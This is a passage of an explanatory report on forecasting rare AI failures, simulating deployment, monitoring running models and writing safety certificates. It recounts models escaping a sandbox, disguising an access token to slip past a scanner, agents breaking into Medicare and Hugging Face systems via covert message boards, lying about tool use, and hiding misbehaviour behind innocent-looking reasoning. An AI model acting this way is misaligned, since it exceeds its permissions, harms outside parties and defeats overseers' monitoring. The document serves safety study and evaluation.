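| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama and Phi-4 look about equally safe after one attempt, but after 10,000 attempts, Llama has answered nearly three times as many of the requests as Phi-4. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond, even to the exact wording the tester used.

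An AI model graded the answers, and with this many answers, even rare grading errors matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make about 63% of requests look dangerous even if the tested model had refused every time. The low figure for Olmo suggests the grader rarely made this mistake, at least with Olmo's refusals, but some of the 74% may still be false alarms.

### Forecasting the worst query

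Repeated attempts also give a tester more information than a plain pass or fail. If a methane alarm sounds at 1%, readings of 0% and 0.9% are both clean, but only one of them is reassuring. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a similar idea to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For each test query, find the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. This is the query's elicitation probability, and it can be far below 1% even when every answer collected so far has been a refusal.
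2. Rank the queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
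5. Extend the line to the share that matters in real use. For 100,000 queries, this is the top 0.001%, because about one query in 100,000 will be that dangerous.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel pattern, which makes the plot become straight at the top end.

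If elicitation probabilities are written as 1 in 10ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's k by the same fraction. Suppose the tenth-highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is one in a million (k = 6) and the highest is one in 10,000 (k = 4). The fraction is then 4/6, or two thirds. For 10,000 queries, k falls to about 2.7, so the worst query should succeed about once in 460 attempts. For 100,000 queries, k is about 1.8, so the worst query should succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

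The forecast can also be fragile. In the example, if the highest probability in the test had happened to be one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the line through the same two points would predict an 18% success rate for the worst of 100,000 queries, about ten times as high. Using ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries are in the test.

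### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse experiments, an AI model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers split these into small test sets and much larger sets that represented real use. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

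Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method usually erred on the side of caution. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

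A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be useful, because a developer often needs to know only whether a failure is likely to appear at all. That depends on the combined risk from all queries as well as the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 queries, with an average error of a factor of 20.

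Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because a computer can calculate this without generating any answers. But real instructions could be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a key term anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

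The method's main assumption is that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. In these experiments that was true by design, since the same AI model wrote both. The 86% therefore measures how well the method extrapolates from few queries to many, but not from one kind of query to another. Real attackers change their approach when the first one fails, and real users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. They suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or a small trial release.

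### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's large record of ChatGPT conversations to forecast how unreleased models would behave. They took a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. A second AI model graded the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searched them for new kinds. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

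This comes close to the random sampling that the rule of three requires. The mix of topics, languages and odd requests comes from what users sent, so nobody has to guess the operational profile.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For the first three releases, the researchers could only test the method's predictions retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 behaviours in advance. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, once they had made the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

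When the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests reuse conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered had only 13 such changes, of which the simulation got 12 right (92%) and the existing tests seven (54%). According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a typical forecast of a rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

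The forecasts did less well against the simplest possible rival, which was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. An earlier calculation had favoured the simulation, until the researchers found that they had copied one of the old rates wrongly. Some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show how mixed the results were:

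| Behaviour | Real rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the change in the first row almost exactly, as lying about tools more than tripled. It did worst on calculator hacking, in the last row, where the model does a sum in its web browser while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as the simulation had predicted, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

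Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better where rates really changed, beating the no-change assumption for eight of those 11 behaviours. But nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change. What a developer sees is the forecast. For six of the 20 behaviours, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of about two or more, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction for four of them. Six is a small number, but it suggests that a forecast of a large change deserves investigation before anyone relies on it. (The study's figure of 84% comes from comparing a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one, which cancels out some of the errors that both share.)

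### Why the largest errors came from the test environment

A forecast like this can fail because users behave differently with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't match the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, taken after its release, and compared the results with its real behaviour. Any difference had to come from the simulation, because the conversations were GPT-5.4's own. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's continuations of GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of using the older conversations.

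Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest error among the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

Tools make realistic testing harder. Calculator hacking depends on a web browser, and a model may use a browser differently if the pages have changed or fail to load. Tests of nuclear valves in an empty pipe had a similar weakness, because the valves closed easily without the flow they would have to close against in use. Letting an unreleased model use live tools would solve this, but the model could then delete real files or leak real data during the test, which is the harm the test is supposed to prevent.

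OpenAI uses another AI model to simulate the tools that the model being tested calls. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by the company's staff. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record of the task, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to outside services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is encouraging, although a difference that the judging model cannot detect may still affect how the tested model behaves.

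### Conversations left out of the sample

A random sample represents only the traffic from which it was drawn. Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models
- temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- requests from other companies' software
- coding work in OpenAI's Codex, apart from the separate experiment on staff
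- OpenAI's own employees, in the main study
- conversations with file attachments, which the system could not process

Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and the researchers say their results best represent the remaining traffic. But the excluded traffic probably differs in important ways. Other companies' software can give the model instructions and tools that no ChatGPT user has, and somebody planning a crime may prefer a temporary chat. The study also simulated only one reply at a time, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long exchange, though early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

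The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in the conversations may not explain all of the variation. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in the first two weeks may not hold in the tenth week, even though the model is the same.

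Outside evaluators cannot see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed to in 2023 and 2024. The rates for ordinary chat were surprisingly close to the real ones, given the age of the data. However, the errors for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the collection contained few of the conditions in which those six behaviours appear.

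### Whether the model can tell

Replaying real conversations also helps reduce evaluation awareness, because there is no artificial scenario for a model to notice. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests as tests. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

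The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone might be checking its work. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of tests designed to reveal deception or cheating. In the simulated conversations, this rate and the two other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

This is much better than the usual position, in which a model can recognise nearly every test. But in the comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. Before a release, the earlier replies come from the older model, and a new model might notice that they are not in its own style. Grading also depends on the model's reasoning, because some of the tracked behaviours, such as stating something it believes to be false, are hard to detect from the answer alone. The rates would therefore become unreliable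 if future models reasoned less openly.

### What the detection limit means at a billion conversations

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also searched about 700,000 real conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and found none. They had specified in advance how to calculate what finding none would rule out. The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

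A misbehaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations would appear about 20 times in 700,000 on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds, each with a 0.5% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. A clean audit therefore supports the claim that no new misbehaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations of the kind sampled.

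A new misbehaviour could occur in 0.00286% of conversations, or about 28,600 times in a billion, without contradicting the audit. Whether that is acceptable depends on the behaviour. Few people would worry if the model did sums in a web browser that often, but it would be a catastrophe if it gave out working instructions for a weapon at the same rate.

The limit also depends heavily on the audit's sensitivity. If the audit caught every case, the rule of three would give a limit of about 4,300 in a billion. If a subtle misbehaviour had to appear 100 times before anyone recognised it as a pattern, the limit would be about 180,000 in a billion. There is little evidence of how sensitive the audit is. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it when they checked.

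OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate its simulations before release can detect is about one in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 in a billion. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion.

### What stress tests still do better

For rare and serious failures, OpenAI continues to rely on stress tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A tester can ask about biological weapons in thousands of ways, although hardly any ordinary user ever will. An inspector gains the same advantage by visiting a mine during a storm instead of on a random day. Stress tests can also include a new tool, whereas replaying old conversations cannot show how users and the model will behave once they have it.

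A stress test doesn't show how often a failure will happen in real use, because testers deliberately choose difficult conditions. Jones and colleagues add that a search for the worst possible prompt can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others because it covers the wrong kinds of prompt. The OpenAI study also found that models recognise most of these tests as tests.

Several newer methods are meant to combine the two approaches by making failures common in the test and then correcting for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version and collect answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully in 100 out of 500 attempts, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate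 for the original is (100/500) × (1/2,000), or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 attempts on the original model would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

In experiments by Angell and colleagues, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simple repetition to reach the same accuracy. It also supplied better inputs for the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, who had mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence. The forecasts were not tested very hard, because the "real use" set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models and single replies.

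In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model will produce a rare failure by gradually blending it with a less safe version of itself and extrapolating from the trend. The estimate can be wrong if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. A commenter on their post objected that if the two versions insult users with different words, the blend will make only the less safe version's insults more common, and the trend will give a false estimate for the original.

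*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages, without access to the model's internals. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce one that never seems to end, then the probability of a seemingly endless answer is one in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to the ones that got furthest, so it doesn't have to wait for the one-in-1,000 event to happen by chance. With as few as 200 attempts, it could estimate how often a model would run on at great length, and it worked on two leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

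But the prompts come from a mathematical recipe that strings together words chosen by another model, not from users, and a different recipe gives a different probability. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a failure will happen in real use. Better sampling reduces the number of tests needed for a given set of conditions, but it does not show whether users will create those conditions.

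Operating conditions are especially hard to anticipate for models that work on their own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to one such model after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed.

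## Monitoring AI systems while they run

OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model because staff were monitoring it while it ran. The protection from such monitoring depends on what it covers, who reads the results, and how quickly they read them.

A running language model leaves several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who usually sees it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The user and the company running the service | Within seconds, if software checks them |
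| Actions with tools, such as running a program or opening a website | The company running the model, and the owner of any system it touches | Within seconds if software checks them, otherwise when somebody reads the logs |
| Stated reasoning | Mainly the developer | The same as for actions |
| Complaints from users | Whoever receives them | Hours to weeks |
| Incidents, where harm may already have happened | The victim, and later perhaps the public | Days to months |

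Few organisations can observe every part of an AI system's operation. A business that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model can read its customers' conversations, but perhaps not the model's reasoning. The model's developer may be able to read the reasoning but not know what the business uses the assistant for. If anybody can download the model, it may run on computers that the developer can't access.

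### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who build, use and test AI systems what makes monitoring difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published as AI 800-4, sort monitoring into six kinds by what it checks:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
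- operations: whether the service stays available across all the computers it runs on
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether they can understand it
- security: whether it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it is good or bad for people more widely

A system can do well on one kind of monitoring and badly on another. For example, an agent (an AI model that acts through tools) might break into a website to answer a question. If the user gets a correct answer and the service stays up, only security monitoring would show a problem.

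Many of the obstacles concern missing information. To notice that answers are getting worse, someone has to know the right answers, which in real use often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or do not exist. The logs of a single task may be scattered over several computers. Employees use AI on personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Pop-up surveys reach mainly people who are unhappy, and incident records depend heavily on what the news covers. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single case.

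Other obstacles would remain even with perfect information. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to do when a monitor found something unusual, and some worried that monitoring might change a model's behavior. Participants also did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST counts any measurement of a system in use as monitoring, even if it is not set up to trigger an alert.

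This evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The remarks can show which problems practitioners have in mind, but not how often each one causes monitoring to fail. The evidence also predates the agents that caused OpenAI's trouble in 2026.

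### A long-running model under watch

The long-running model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI describes two incidents that led the company to pause the model and change how it was monitored.

In the first case, during an internal test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only on the company's chat service. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

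In the second, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A scanner that checks for a complete token would not flag either piece.

OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. If the sequence appears to be heading past a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.

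To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The outcome was minor because the command timed out, but the same command could have done real damage under other conditions.

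OpenAI does not give a detection rate, and the model may not have misbehaved again in every replay. The replays also came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they provide little evidence of how well the monitor would detect new ones. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and after several weeks reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. That result covers only the monitor's first weeks of use and only sessions with those safeguards. On 20 July, the day it published its account, OpenAI also found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into another company.

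### How long detection took

Two break-ins by OpenAI models in the summer of 2026 left enough records to measure the delay. In both cases, the models were being tested rather than used by the public, and they ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its released products. They broke into systems that were in ordinary use.

The first was a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions. It read non-public files and left a small test file behind. This happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June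 in America). OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had opened patient records.

OpenAI found the break-in during a later review of billions of test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August, perhaps because of the time difference. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

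The second target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the attack explains that agents taking a hacking test suspected that Hugging Face held the answers. The agents reached the internet on 8 July through a server meant only to supply them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they copied four private code collections and gained administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's computers.

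| | Medicare website (Australian dates) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI's delay, from the start of the break-in | About 54 days | 9 days |
| OpenAI told the owner | 10 September | 20 July |
| The owner first knew of a break-in | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 16 July, from its own investigation |

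In the Medicare case, OpenAI had kept records of its agents' actions but seems to have searched them for this kind of behaviour only weeks later. Because logs preserve evidence of brief events, periodic inspection of logs can find an event that periodic inspection of the running system would almost certainly miss. But it finds the event after the harm, so it cannot support a claim that somebody will catch the hazard in time. Services Australia missed the break-in too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

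In the Hugging Face case, each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an unrelated alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were behaving strangely inside its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its records of the attack included the name of an OpenAI server. Without the alarm, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

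The nine days also exclude some earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the software server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the server, a second alert led OpenAI to take it offline and repair it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board out of folder names.

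OpenAI's monitoring had detected a hazard two weeks before the attack, much as the officials at Burradon had seen a lamp fill with burning gas weeks before the explosion. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the two earlier alerts or the alarm on 19 July.

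OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If true, that is reassuring about those products, but a test that can reach the internet can harm outsiders just as ordinary use can, so it needs monitoring that is at least as good.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's stated reasoning can reveal a plan before any single action does. The model that split the access token wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned to monitor its models' reasoning more widely.

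Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is going to do, and training can weaken that connection. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model during training whenever a second model that read its reasoning caught it misbehaving. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. Training a model to set off fewer alarms may therefore reduce the alarms without improving its behaviour.

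A model's reasoning can also mislead when nobody has trained it to look harmless. Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on subtly harmful medical advice. When the model later gave harmful answers, the reasoning before them often sounded like a harmless justification, and a monitor failed to flag it.

Other evidence supports monitoring a model's reasoning. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a model learned to cheat during its training. In 40% to 80% of its bad responses, the reasoning was bad but the final answer was acceptable, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed them. It makes sense to read the reasoning and take alarming remarks seriously, but to treat reasoning that looks fine as only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

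### When the model changes after its tests

Developers update models after release, sometimes without changing the name, and businesses retrain them for special tasks. According to Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The fourth premise, that nothing relevant has changed since the inspection, can therefore fail without the user noticing.

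A model that kept learning from its users would change even without an update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests that sound like hacking. Many of the users who object are honest security professionals. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it refuses less and less often, even though nobody has attacked it. According to the article, leading models did not yet learn this way on a large scale. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is looking up a stored note, and the model itself does not change.

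The article suggests keeping a log of everything such a model learns, and testing it again whenever it moves too far from the version testers approved. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how to measure that distance. A model that learns from all its conversations may also learn from frequent tests, and get better at passing them without getting safer.

Sampling error is already a problem for models that change in separate steps. Suppose a model gives 4 bad answers out of 1,000 before an update and 9 out of 1,000 after it. The rate has more than doubled, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time if the update had changed nothing. If the counts were 40 and 90 out of 10,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

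Kaplan published a method in October 2026 for telling real changes, which he calls drift, from noise:

1. Put the same questions to the same model twice. Any difference between the two sets of answers is noise.
2. Retrain copies of the model on advice of which a known share is harmful, and find the smallest share whose effect the questions can detect.
3. Compare the model before and after the real change, using the same questions. If some questions are paraphrases of one another, count them as one, because their answers are related.
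4. If no difference appears, calculate how large a change the test could have missed.

The last step does the same job as the upper bound in the rule of three.

Kaplan tried this on two small open models and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. The drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed it. The method is too coarse to detect changes in rare failures, such as an update raising the rate of some dangerous answer from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

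One of the two models reasons before it answers. Even when 75% of the advice in its training was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice. They changed noticeably only when the harmful share reached 90%. But when Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as that share rose. Reading the reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because the reasoning looked about as good as the answers.

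The companies that run these models often shorten the reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. The reasoning setting is therefore an operating condition, and a test with reasoning on does not cover the model with reasoning off. Measurements of the model's internal activity did show the drift at every stage, but they require access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators of commercial models do not have.

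### The case against watching everything

People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and a monitor that reads every conversation reads this too. Even with names removed, the time and details of a conversation can identify the person. Summaries protect privacy better but lose some detail that investigators need. Rao and colleagues also report that companies may be unable to share logs with outsiders because the law requires users' consent or because they have promised business customers confidentiality.

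Monitoring costs money as well. A second model has to process the first one's output, and people have to check the alarms. If a company runs a million sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

Reading a random sample of sessions is cheaper and intrudes on fewer people, but like occasional gas readings in a mine, it can reveal a problem while missing most cases. If agents break into outside systems in 1,000 out of 10 million sessions, a reviewer who reads 1% of the sessions will see about ten of the break-ins and miss about 990.

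A company can also watch every session for a few kinds of action, such as scanning a network or using somebody else's password. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a security tool that looked for unusual activity on the network and in user accounts. Watching for such actions intrudes much less on privacy than reading conversations, but it would not detect a chatbot giving somebody dangerous medical advice.

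## What a certificate can claim

A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised party that a system meets stated requirements. People often take it to mean more than the inspector established, as drivers do with the MOT. An issuer can prevent some of these misreadings by writing the limits of the evidence on the certificate.

### The parts of a certificate

Certificates for equipment used in explosive atmospheres are limited to certain operating conditions. A certified lamp or motor must not ignite the gas around it, but the usual standard applies to ordinary air between −20 and 60°C, at a pressure of 80,000 to 110,000 pascals. If the certificate number ends in X, the user must also follow special conditions listed in the certificate.

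Thorsten Arnhold, a former chairman of the international scheme that certifies this equipment, writes in the trade magazine Hazardex that pass-or-fail tests work only under narrowly defined conditions. Hydrogen, for example, is economical to use only at very high pressure or as a liquid at −253°C, far outside the standard range. A certifier then has to judge how much the difference matters, or add a safety margin, which raises the cost.

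Arnhold recommends a distinction from ISO/IEC 17029, a 2019 standard. An assessor can verify existing results by checking that they are true, but can only validate a prediction by checking that it is plausible. For example, an assessor can verify that 300 gas readings were clean, but can only validate the claim that the mine will be safe all winter. Any certificate that lasts longer than the inspection includes some prediction.

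For a condition-dependent hazard, a certificate needs five parts:

- the version of the system that the inspector examined, including any settings that affect the hazard
- the operating conditions within which the result holds
- the evidence, including how many tests there were and how well they detect the hazard
- an expiry date
- the events that suspend the certificate before it expires

An authority can set the expiry date using the earlier calculation of how confidence in a clean result falls over time. Suppose an inspector is 99% confident that a hazard is absent, the hazard has a 2% chance of arising each month, and the authority wants confidence to stay above 95%. The certificate should then last two months, because 0.99 × 0.98² is just over 95%.

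An expiry date allows for changes that nobody notices. A certificate can also list noticeable events that suspend it, such as a miner breaking into an old tunnel, but these work only if the news reaches someone with the power to stop the system. California had that power in October 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

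### Two certificates rewritten

Suppose an inspector certifies a gassy mine with the words "no hazard found", and a testing company does the same for an AI agent that handles email and appointments for office staff. With invented figures, fuller versions might look like this:

| | Gassy mine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| System version | North district, with the ventilation plan of 1 March | One dated release of the model, with reasoning switched on, the instructions of 1 March, and access to email and calendars only |
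| Conditions | Falls in air pressure of up to 3,000 pascals in ten hours, the steepest during any visit | Tasks from the company's own staff, lasting up to two hours |
| Evidence | 100 visits on random shifts, 12 of them while pressure was falling fast, with no reading above 1% methane. Monitors cut the power in every test with gas. | 3,000 past tasks, chosen at random and replayed, with no attempt to enter a system without permission. The monitor caught all 60 attempts that testers staged. |
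| What the evidence supports | The 95% upper bound on the share of shifts with more than 1% methane at the measuring points is 3%, or 22% when pressure is falling fast. | The 95% upper bound on such attempts is one task in 1,000. For attempts like the staged ones, the bound on the share that the monitor misses is 5%. |
| Expiry | Two months | Two months |
| Suspended by | A forecast of a steeper fall in pressure, a failed monitor, a change in ventilation, a breakthrough into old workings, or methane at 2% | A new model, instruction or tool, a failed monitor, or any real attempt to enter a system without permission |

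The 22% is the most useful number in the certificate, though the mine owner might prefer to leave it out. Twelve visits are too few to rule out gas appearing in a fifth of storms, but they don't show that it appears that often. The manager can arrange more visits during storms or keep the miners out until the pressure settles. The first suspending event also gives the barometer a purpose, whereas the British Act of 1872 required the instrument but no response to it.

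For the AI agent, the evidence does not rule out an attempt in one of every 1,000 tasks, which would mean ten attempts a week if the company runs 10,000 tasks a week. If the monitor missed 5% of them, one would get past it every two weeks on average. The agent may also have recognised the replays as tests, and real attempts may be harder to catch than staged ones.

### Approving a design and watching it in service

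Aviation authorities issue a type certificate for an aircraft's design and a certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft built to it, and they continue to oversee those aircraft afterward. In the United States, an aircraft's certificate normally has no expiry date but is valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. European authorities require a review every year. Manufacturers must report serious defects, and the authority can respond with an airworthiness directive, which obliges owners to inspect, repair or ground every aircraft of that type.

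The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on the response. The design, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in March 2017, included software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when one sensor indicated that it was too high. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, but the crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot. The same aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board.

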